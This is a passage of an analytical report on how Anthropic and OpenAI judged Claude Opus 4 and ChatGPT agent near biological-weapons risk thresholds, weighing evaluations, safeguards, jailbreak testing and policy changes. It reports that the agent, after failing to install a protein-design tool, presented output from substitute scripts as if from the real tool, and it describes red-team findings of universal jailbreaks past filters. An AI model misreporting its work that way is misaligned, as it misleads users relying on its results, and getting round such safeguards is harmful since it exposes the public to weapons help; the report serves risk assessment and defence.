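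Even if the agent were no better than o3 and had a 15% chance of getting each of the ten questions right, it would answer four or more correctly about one time in twenty. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. SecureBio had also deliberately picked questions that suited the agent's search abilities and that o3 found hard, so the gap would be smaller on biology questions in general.

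SecureBio's practical computer tasks gave an uneven picture:

- The agent wrote code to design DNA fragments for a common assembly technique, with a perfect score in nearly every run.
- It partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen despite an established control, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It failed to install a tool for designing proteins, wrote substitute scripts, and then presented their output as if it had come from the real tool.

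SecureBio had seen o3 do the same thing after similar failures. An experienced scientist might notice the false results, but a novice might spend weeks working from them.

Two virologists from SecureBio, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. They could also combine several requests into one, so a single conversation covered background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice. This saves effort for someone who already knows what to ask for, but it is less clear how much it would help someone who doesn't.

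### Who would benefit most?

OpenAI had seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent, then fill in a survey about how well it had done and how much it would help different kinds of users. On average, they rated its success at their tasks about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It was roughly as good as a specialist at answering questions and troubleshooting, but less reliable at carrying out tasks itself, partly because of technical glitches and incomplete responses.

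The specialists thought the agent could help people substantially, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who had laboratory experience and judgement. For these users, it might reduce days of research to minutes. An inexperienced person, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to recognise bad advice. The agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a partly experienced person. The specialists thought the real danger would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

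The specialists' main finding does not fit well with a threshold that is supposed to be about novices, because a graduate student with laboratory experience seems to have more than the basic background in OpenAI's definition. The finding is closer to a separate scenario in the company's threat analysis, in which a model helps experts make, modify and use known biological threats. But OpenAI did not make help for experts part of its High threshold. If the people who gained most from the agent were already trained, the survey is stronger evidence that the agent was dangerous when used by some people than that it had crossed the High threshold.

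The specialists were also estimating how useful the agent would be to other people, without seeing those people use it. An expert can easily overestimate or underestimate this. Advice that looks complete to a virologist may leave out steps that virologists take for granted, and an explanation that teaches an expert nothing may be what a beginner needs.

Nolan reported that Boaz Barak, the OpenAI employee who called the risk "very real", argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones. Security therefore depends more, in his view, on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought that without safeguards the agent "could narrow that knowledge gap". The agent's results on written questions are evidence for this, but they are much weaker evidence about laboratory skills.

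### The novice quiz study

OpenAI ran one experiment with novices. It first tested the method on experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety. It then worked with a vendor to recruit contractors with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. It asked everyone to spend at least a day getting to know the agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes. They could use search engines and other resources but no large language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other.

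Each quiz had 10–15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin, a poison found in the seeds of a tropical plant, or anthrax, a bacterial agent. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

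Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI explained its "±" figures, which are 95% confidence intervals for the averages. They make it possible to estimate the uncertainty in each difference. For two separate groups, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

abrin: √(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9.0 points

anthrax: √(7.4² + 9.7²) ≈ 12.2 points

The agent's effect on abrin quiz scores could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, and its effect on anthrax quiz scores from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11. Both ranges include zero, so the study does not show that the agent helped, but they also include gains that might matter.

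Most participants seem to have swapped conditions between the quizzes, since 48 people took the anthrax quiz without the agent and 48 took the abrin quiz with it. If these were the same people, and they were better at such quizzes than the others, the agent would have looked more helpful than it was on abrin and less helpful than it was on anthrax. Averaging the two differences in scores would cancel this out and leave a gain of about 2.5 points. OpenAI did not explain why only 33 people took the anthrax quiz with the agent when 38 took the abrin quiz without it.

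**What OpenAI tested.** Instead of testing whether the agent had any effect, OpenAI tested whether it had a large one. It measured the size of the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average with agent − average without agent) ÷ standard deviation

OpenAI set its benchmark at d = 0.6 and called this a large effect, although by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The company did not publish the standard deviations, but the confidence intervals imply that they were about 22 points on the abrin quiz and 26 on the anthrax quiz. The agent would have had to raise the average score by about 13 points on abrin or 16 on anthrax to reach the benchmark. The observed values of d were roughly 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

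OpenAI then reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Here the p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as high as the observed one if the true effect were exactly 0.6. With a true effect of that size, only 5% of such studies would have produced a result as low as OpenAI's for abrin, and only 1% for anthrax. These high p-values are good reasons to doubt that the effect was as large as 0.6.

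An effect of 0.4, or about 9 points on the abrin quiz, could easily have gone undetected. The figures do not mean there was a 95% or 99% chance that the agent was useless.

OpenAI's conclusion that the tests indicated the absence of a large effect holds up because the p-values were so close to 1. Its own explanation, that the tests were "non-significant", is slightly wrong, because a p-value of 0.5 would also have been non-significant but would have left a large effect quite plausible. Testing directly whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01 and made the reasoning easier to follow.

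The averages may also hide variation between people. The confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation on the abrin quiz was about 13 points without the agent and about 27 with it. Some people with the agent may therefore have done much better than anyone without it, while others did worse. The most successful novices matter more than the average one, because an attack needs only one successful person, but OpenAI did not publish individual scores.

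The most important limitation is that participants used an early version of the product through its ordinary web interface, with its safeguards on. The model's safety training could make it refuse to answer, and a monitoring system could block dangerous material. A small difference in scores might therefore mean that the model had little to offer, or that it could have helped a great deal but the safeguards prevented it. Refusals could also have lowered some scores by using up part of the hour. A third group using the helpful-only model would have distinguished between these possibilities.

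In its planning trial, Anthropic tried to measure the underlying model by having people use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, whereas OpenAI's study tested the product with its safeguards in place.

The quiz results therefore neither support nor contradict OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High. OpenAI reported them among its tests of safeguards, not as evidence about the threshold, and later cited them as a reason to think that users could not gradually extract dangerous information through many harmless-looking questions. They are weak evidence even for that, because participants had an hour, while OpenAI's own analysis assumed that an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months.

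### The argument from small steps

No test result was decisive, so OpenAI's decision depended largely on its argument about cumulative progress. That argument corrects a weakness in how companies assess new models.

OpenAI defines its High threshold relative to the tools available in 2021. In practice it is much easier to compare a new model with the last one, and a model that is only slightly better than an acceptable one will seem acceptable too. OpenAI's framework encourages this to some extent. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model adapted from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. A company could apply that rule correctly many times in a row and end up with a model far more capable than the one it originally cleared. Anthropic warned of the same problem, which it called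 a "frog-boiling effect".

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale of ability, four successive models have true abilities of 93, 96, 99 and 102, and tests can be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction. Each improvement is 3 points, which is smaller than the possible error, so a developer that looks only for a clear change from one model to the next may never find one, even though the fourth model is past the threshold.

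Now suppose that the developer adds safeguards as soon as a model scores 95 or more, because its true ability might then be 100. The fourth model will score at least 97, so the developer is certain to act by then. But it might act as early as the first model, which could score as high as 98 even though its true ability is 7 points below the threshold. When the developer acts depends partly on luck in testing, so someone who knew only the date could not tell which model had crossed the threshold.

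The rule makes sense if acting too late would be much worse than acting too early. Unnecessary safeguards do some harm, mainly by leaving biologists' legitimate questions unanswered, but a company can loosen them later. NTI praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* likewise argued for using safeguards when they might be needed, without waiting for proof that they are. These arguments are about when to take precautions, so they would be just as good if the agent had in fact been below the threshold.

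The developer in the example knows where the threshold is and how wrong its tests can be, but OpenAI's real position was less clear. It had published no score that corresponded to High, and it warned that its calculated error margins could be too narrow because they reflected variation between a model's attempts at the same questions, but not all the variation between questions. None of its written tests directly compared novices using the model with novices using the tools of 2021. "On the cusp" was therefore a judgement by OpenAI's staff, made without any measurement of the distance to the threshold.

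The same reasoning applies to the models on either side of ChatGPT agent. If o3 was already on the cusp in April, the small improvement that produced it could have crossed the threshold. If the agent was still a little below the threshold, a later model would have been the first to cross it. SecureBio found the agent better at combining information from many sources, which gave OpenAI a reason to single it out, but no published result shows that this was the ability novices had been missing.

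This reasoning makes OpenAI's April decision about o3 harder to defend than its July decision about the agent. If OpenAI's tests could barely distinguish the agent from o3, and could not rule out that the agent was High, they probably could not rule it out for o3 either. OpenAI did not reclassify o3 when it announced its decision about the agent.

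## What did the declarations oblige the companies to do?

Under the companies' own frameworks, the declarations required Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI to meet its conditions for releasing a model rated High.

### Filters, bans and vetted access

Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan what users type and what Claude Opus 4 writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous information. To build them, Anthropic listed forbidden uses, harmless uses, and legitimate uses close to the forbidden ones, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. For those, Anthropic still had its older measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

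Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to prevent prolonged help, not to stop people from getting single facts that they could easily look up. It expected that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Slower, more powerful monitors also check conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer. Anthropic uses their results to see how often the classifiers miss something dangerous or block something harmless.

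OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on "dual-use" biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. Two automated filters also screen everything the agent handles. The first identifies conversations about biology, and the second checks whether an answer is safe to show. OpenAI scans conversations to find users trying to create a biological threat, bans their accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and may report extreme cases to the police.

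These measures also hinder legitimate biologists. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's second filter caught about 84% of the dangerous exchanges, but about 35% of those it flagged were safe. Both companies therefore planned exceptions for researchers they had vetted. Anthropic could exempt a customer from some of the filters after checking that the organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the rules in the past. OpenAI was still building its programme when it launched the agent. Its vetted users would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but no help with weapons.

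### Protecting the model from theft

Filters and bans do not stop someone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. A thief could run the model on other computers, where the company could not monitor or restrict it.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. Another requires employees to get a second person's approval before accessing the weights, and that approval expires after a limited time. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5–10% range it expected in its policy.

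OpenAI's system card has only a short passage on security. It lists general measures such as access controls and monitoring, and names the teams responsible, but gives no figures.

### Capability and risk after safeguards

OpenAI had considered earlier models such as o3 safe enough to release partly because it judged their biological abilities to be below its High threshold. It could not use that argument for ChatGPT agent, so its case for releasing the agent depended on the safeguards. For the same reason, Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 also depended on safeguards.

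It is harder for a company to keep arguing that a model is safe because of its safeguards than because it lacks dangerous abilities. If a model can't do anything useful to an attacker, a user gains little by getting past its filters. Safeguards on a capable model have to withstand every new trick that users invent after its release.

OpenAI wrote that with its protections in place, "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. Elsewhere in the same system card, it accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, meaning a way to get the model to ignore its restrictions on nearly any question in a field. OpenAI considered the remaining risk small enough because such a method would be hard to find, users who looked for one might get banned, and the company expected to fix any that were discovered publicly.

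OpenAI's test results help to explain why both companies worried so much about universal jailbreaks. On difficult prompts written by biosafety experts, the agent's training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time, which leaves 12.1% for the filters to catch. The first filter recognised 96.0% of biology-related content in its own test, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous exchanges in another. If the layers failed independently and the three tests were comparable, the share of these difficult prompts that got a dangerous answer past every layer would be:

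0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4%

An attacker who needed dozens of answers would almost never get them all at that rate, and each failed attempt would increase the chance of a ban. But the layers may not fail independently. A method that gets past all of them once may work again, and then the second answer would take far less effort than the first. The 2.4% is therefore only an illustration, and it is a poor guide to how often a skilled and persistent attacker would succeed.

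Anthropic had tested an earlier version of its classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. The answers they got were also usually less detailed than the unprotected model's would have been. However, the classifiers Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might be easier to get past.

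The date when a model starts to pose a risk depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities, because an answer that a filter blocks helps nobody. Even if Claude Opus 4 was past the CBRN-3 threshold when Anthropic released it on 22 May, the release need not have raised the risk to the public if the safeguards stopped every attacker. If someone had found a reliable way around them in August, the risk from that model would have begun then, without any announcement.

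### Who decided, and what could outsiders see?

In both companies, the people who assessed the danger also assessed the safeguards. Anthropic's policy gave both decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their conclusions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, before going ahead. Under the policy, a third party would also review each year whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

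At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the agent as High and then found the safeguards sufficient. It relied on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of that report.

Outside experts contributed to both decisions. Deloitte and SecureBio tested Claude and helped Anthropic work out how attackers might use a model. SecureBio also advised OpenAI on its attack scenarios and tested the agent. The two declarations are therefore not fully independent evidence. If SecureBio's specialists were too worried about AI models, or not worried enough, both companies may have repeated their mistake.

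OpenAI gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, early access to prototypes, and they tested the safeguards using questions OpenAI supplied. The British institute also saw material that ordinary users could not, including the second filter's reasoning and OpenAI's written rules on dangerous content. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system, so the system card contains no result from the institute for the repaired version. The card also reports no judgement by either government on whether the model had reached High.

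FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent's safeguards over two weeks. It found three partial weaknesses but thought the agent resisted attempts to extract biological information better than other models it had tested in a similar way.

The public saw much less. Anthropic did not describe its main attack scenarios, and it removed company secrets, material that might help attackers and unfinished analyses from its safeguards report. It had already withheld some test thresholds and scores, while OpenAI published no threshold scores for the agent's biological tests. The scenarios determine which answers the filters block and which test scores should cause alarm, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies were guarding against the right threats, though secrecy about how an attack might work is easy to defend.

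### Did Anthropic weaken its promises?

On the day Claude Opus 4 launched, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest commitments. His post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cites the 2023 version of the company's policy, in which Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely objected that Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4.

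Anthropic did promise, in September 2023, to define its ASL-4 tests before first training an ASL-3 model, an even earlier deadline than release. A spokesperson told Lovely that this version of the policy was outdated and referred him to the October 2024 revision, which applied "ASL" only to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. That revision is a weak defence by itself, because in it Anthropic still described the ASL-4 thresholds as "forthcoming".

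In the 31 March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold and said it had decided "not to maintain" the promise to define each level's tests in advance, which it thought would add unnecessary complexity. After Lovely published, Anthropic told him that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. He replied that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed tests.

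Anthropic therefore did not break this promise on 22 May, because it had withdrawn the promise 52 days earlier. It had also defined the next threshold and run three tests for it. But the policy still did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic said it would describe in a future update. Lovely had good reason to ask what a commitment is worth if a company can drop it shortly before it applies. His word "quietly" is only partly fair, because the policy's changelog states the decision, but the main version history on Anthropic's website did not highlight it.

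A commenter under the post wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken even the original promise, since it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was past the threshold. That defence is difficult because, under the 2023 wording, the deadline came when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, which Anthropic designed to give warning before a model reached the threshold.

Another commenter raised a second change, which concerned employees who might steal the model. Lovely considered it a more significant retreat. In March 2025, Anthropic had promised protection against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version that took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, also excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" on its website.

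Anthropic argued in the changelog that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. It added that relatively few employees would be able to steal the model, but did not say how many.

This argument overlooks that a thief might publish the weights, so one dishonest employee could give many people an unprotected model. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 also warned that stolen weights would allow the prolonged, unmonitored use that Anthropic feared most. The new rule requiring a second person's approval makes theft by a single employee harder, even though the policy no longer demanded protection against everyone with such access. The policy texts show that Anthropic lowered its security standard just before it had to meet it, but not whether it would have failed the old one.

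The standard for preventing misuse had also loosened. In 2023, Anthropic described a commitment not to release an ASL-3 model until "thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". By May 2025, its policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which Anthropic interpreted as putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely attacks. It acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible but thought the benefit would not justify the burden. It also said its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help or who used methods it had not focused on. The new standard is more realistic, since no test can show that there is no risk, but it is also much easier to meet.

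### Was OpenAI's security good enough?

OpenAI's framework requires a High model to be protected against theft as well as misuse. The company wrote that it was "implementing safeguards consistent with High capability models", but it did not say whether its security controls met the framework's standard. OpenAI explained that it had confined details that might help attackers to its internal report. That is a good reason not to publish how the controls work, but it does not explain why the company did not say whether they met the standard. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had fulfilled this part of its obligations.

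The Nuclear Threat Initiative was more positive about OpenAI's approach as a whole. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised the company's precaution, detailed system card and extensive outside testing. But she wrote that the "real test" would be how the protections performed over the following months. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it would detect people with bad intentions.

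### Could other motives have affected the timing?

A company has commercial reasons to declare late. Safeguards use extra computing power and block some legitimate customers, and a competitor without them could offer a more convenient product. Lovely reported that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company had told him in 2024 that voluntary rules work only for a time, and that competitive pressure overrides them as AI approaches human-level ability. He also cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Hurried testing could miss a dangerous ability, but the report came out three months before ChatGPT agent launched, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI tested the agent.

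Under Anthropic's policy, competition could weaken its safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were. By 2025, it had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would openly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic did not use this exception for Claude Opus 4.

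Companies may also have reasons to declare early. A warning that a model might help to make weapons suggests that the model is powerful, which could attract customers and investors. It could also help a company influence regulation. Anthropic was open about part of this, writing in its policy that it hoped to set an industry standard and possibly inform regulators. Anthropic said it acted early to have the protections ready in time.

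The published evidence does not show which motives mattered. Anthropic accepted real costs by putting classifiers on its best model, which is evidence against the declaration being only publicity. It kept Claude Sonnet 4 on the cheaper ASL-2 protections, which is consistent with trying to limit costs, but the two models' test results also gave it a reason to treat them differently. OpenAI made its declaration eight weeks after Anthropic, when such a warning was no longer new and may have carried less risk to its reputation, but nothing it published shows that this affected its decision.

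Commercial plans affected the dates of the declarations. Both companies made their declarations on the day they launched a product, after testing the model in private. If either had postponed its launch by a month, its declaration would probably have come a month later too, even with the same model and test results.

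## Do the companies' written tests measure the ability to make a weapon?

Both declarations relied mostly on tests that people or models completed on a computer. The usefulness of those tests for estimating the onset date depends on how much good answers would help someone carry out an attack.

### From a test score to an attack

A novice attempting a biological attack would need to know the methods, have a workable plan, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work by hand, keep going after failed experiments, and release the agent. The 2025 tests covered some of these requirements better than others.

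| Requirement | What the 2025 tests covered | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Several sets of questions, most at expert level | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
| A workable plan | Anthropic's planning trial and long virology tasks | Whether any of the plans would work |
| Materials | Computer tasks about getting past controls on DNA orders and pathogens | Actually buying or obtaining anything |
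| Hands-on skill | Written questions about failed experiments | Any work in a laboratory |
| Persistence | Almost nothing: two days at most in Anthropic's trial, an hour per quiz in OpenAI's | Weeks or months of failure |
| Release | One stage of OpenAI's long-form questions | Everything practical |

Weakness at one step of a project matters more than strength at another. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a later model for biologists, explains that errors compound from step to step, so one step that usually fails can hold back the whole project.

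Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of learning what to do and a 10% chance of managing the laboratory work, and everything else is certain. The overall chance of success is 1%, and a model that makes the chance of learning what to do 90% raises the overall chance to 9%. If the chance of managing the laboratory work is only 0.1%, the same model raises the overall chance from 0.01% to 0.09%. The model makes success nine times as likely in both cases, and it would get the same score on a knowledge test, but the danger is a hundred times greater in the first case.

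Real requirements also affect one another, which makes the calculation harder. For example, good advice after a failed experiment makes it easier to persist, and a better plan may require fewer rare materials.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the knowledge test that comes closest to practical laboratory work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test, which was designed to measure the kind of troubleshooting advice that virologists usually get from colleagues, much of it unwritten.

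SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions. SecureBio threw out any question non-experts could answer by searching the web, and ended up with 322, of which 221 contain an image. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

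Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to the methods they had named as their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. These results came out in April 2025, a month before Claude Opus 4, and the OECD soon added an entry on them to its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025).

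The experts' average was low largely because the answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio suspects that models do well because they have absorbed the writings of very many specialists. A model that outscores a virologist on this test has therefore done something like pool the opinions of many specialists, which is useful to a person with a failed experiment but doesn't make the model a better virologist.

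*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, drew the much larger conclusion that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". SecureBio was more careful, pointing out that every method in the test is a standard one that scientists use daily for beneficial research, and that the test doesn't measure hazardousness as such.

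SecureBio also considered the objection that only someone with considerable expertise could ask such detailed questions. It partly agreed, but replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing an expert's advice. This may be right, but the VCT can't confirm it, because the question writers already knew which details of the failed experiment mattered and which image to include. A novice might leave out the detail that explains the failure.

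### Why is the expert average 22.1% in one test and 40% in another?

Anthropic compared Claude with an expert average of 22.1%, while OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with a human average of 40% on 350 virology questions, also from SecureBio. The averages most likely differ because the companies scored the questions differently.

Anthropic used the "multiple select" format, in which several statements may be true and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. OpenAI's July system card calls its version multiple choice without giving details. But its *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, describes the scoring of a 350-question SecureBio set as "single select", meaning one option is chosen.

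Someone who guesses will pick the one correct answer from five options 20% of the time, but will mark five true-or-false statements all correctly only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Even a virologist who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get all five right on only about 24% of questions (0.75⁵), which is close to the experts' actual average.

Models show a similar gap between the two formats. OpenAI's deep research tool, which ran on an early version of o3, scored 62% in the single-select format, while o3 scored 43.8% on the multiple-select VCT. The question sets were not identical and deep research could browse the web, so the format may not account for the whole difference. But Ho and Berg noted that models scored lower in the multiple-select format than on either ordinary multiple choice or written answers. OpenAI had switched to the multiple-select format by June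 2026.

Whether a model "beats the experts" depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so the two averages don't show that OpenAI found better virologists or set a stricter standard. Neither rule has a known connection to what a novice could do in a laboratory.

### Epoch AI's criticism

Three weeks after Claude Opus 4 launched, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about biological risk. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

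Ho and Berg thought the VCT was by far the most informative of these tests, because it was difficult and covered practical virology. WMDP questions often reminded them of a science quiz. They also doubted the value of ProtocolQA, which puts deliberate errors into protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Their main point was that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but a high score is "highly ambiguous", because question sets almost always miss the complications of real work. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* had applied the same reasoning to o1-preview, a model from September 2024. It argued that if a model clearly failed a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, that would be solid evidence that it couldn't meaningfully help a novice in a laboratory. But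 the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, while human experts using Google scored roughly 79%. So this test had stopped providing that reassurance eight months before Anthropic's declaration.

Ho and Berg found two major gaps. One was the physical part of tacit knowledge, which people learn with their hands. The other was access to a well-equipped virology laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. They didn't think either gap proved the sceptics right, because virologists who discuss the dangers of synthetic viruses do not single out manual skill as the main obstacle, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories.

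Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for their results. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published no biological test results at all, and companies rarely ran each other's private tests. Nobody knew, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although Ho and Berg considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. If another company's model would have scored just as high a month earlier, the date of Anthropic's result mainly reflects which company ran the trial rather than when the risk arose.

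Ho and Berg's verdict that Anthropic was "largely justified" follows from the same asymmetry between low and high scores. They thought laboratory trials would provide much better evidence, but warned that a trial might overestimate the help from AI if the tasks were too simple or the organisers supplied a ready-made laboratory. It might underestimate the help if the participants had less time and determination than a real attacker.

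### Anthropic's answer to the sceptics

In September 2025, Anthropic published a defence of its concern about biological weapons. It did not name Epoch AI but addressed much of the same criticism. Anthropic repeated that text-based trials such as its own are "imperfect proxies" for real attacks, and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It argued that the planning trial had still shown that better help for non-experts was plausible.

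Anthropic gave two reasons to think that the untested links might be weaker barriers than sceptics supposed. The first is that DNA synthesis has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits, and ordinary molecular biology equipment is easy to get, so a lack of information now accounts for more of the difficulty than it used to.

The second reason came from a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge "may not be as significant of a bottleneck as many have suggested".

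That reading is reasonable, but it supports Anthropic's concern less than it seems to. If novices can follow a protocol with only the internet, the need for manual skill is a weaker barrier than sceptics hope, but a model also has less to add at that step. Growing a dangerous virus is much harder than following a basic protocol, so the pilot can't show whether a lack of skill would stop a novice there. Anthropic called the pilot very small and its protocols fairly basic, and was helping to pay for a larger study.

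### Novices with models against novices with the internet

The most thorough written experiment is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026). "In silico" means on a computer. The experiment compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, used eight sets of tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

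Of the 57 novices, ten came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, including English, film and psychology. They answered the knowledge questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the coding and multi-step tasks, usually one each, and worked either with or without models throughout.

Overall, the study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) and not the accuracy itself. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%:

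odds without models: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with models: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%

Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its original level. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to roughly 12% and 27%, so even the lower end is more than double the original accuracy. But novices with models still got most of the answers wrong, at least under strict marking.

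| Task set | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | No comparison |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, on which the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. Novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had 15 to 30. The extra time can't explain the result by itself, because novices without models had the same limit and did far worse.

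The size of the gain partly reflects how SecureBio built its tests. It filtered the VCT, human pathogen and molecular biology tests to remove every question that non-experts could answer with a web search. The internet-only group had to rely on web searches, so it was almost certain to score low, and a low starting score makes any improvement look large as a ratio. A web search would solve many steps of a real project, so the ratio there would probably be smaller.

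The 13-hour task, Long-Form Virology, was also the only one on which models made no significant difference. Participants worked through, on paper, the steps of constructing a virus. Everyone received the scientific paper that describes the underlying method, so the models could not help them find it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. If they are right, much of a model's help to novices is in finding the right source. The result is also hard to interpret because the instructions contained a mistake and there were only about 15 participants. Both groups scored zero on another task, which involved getting past DNA screening.

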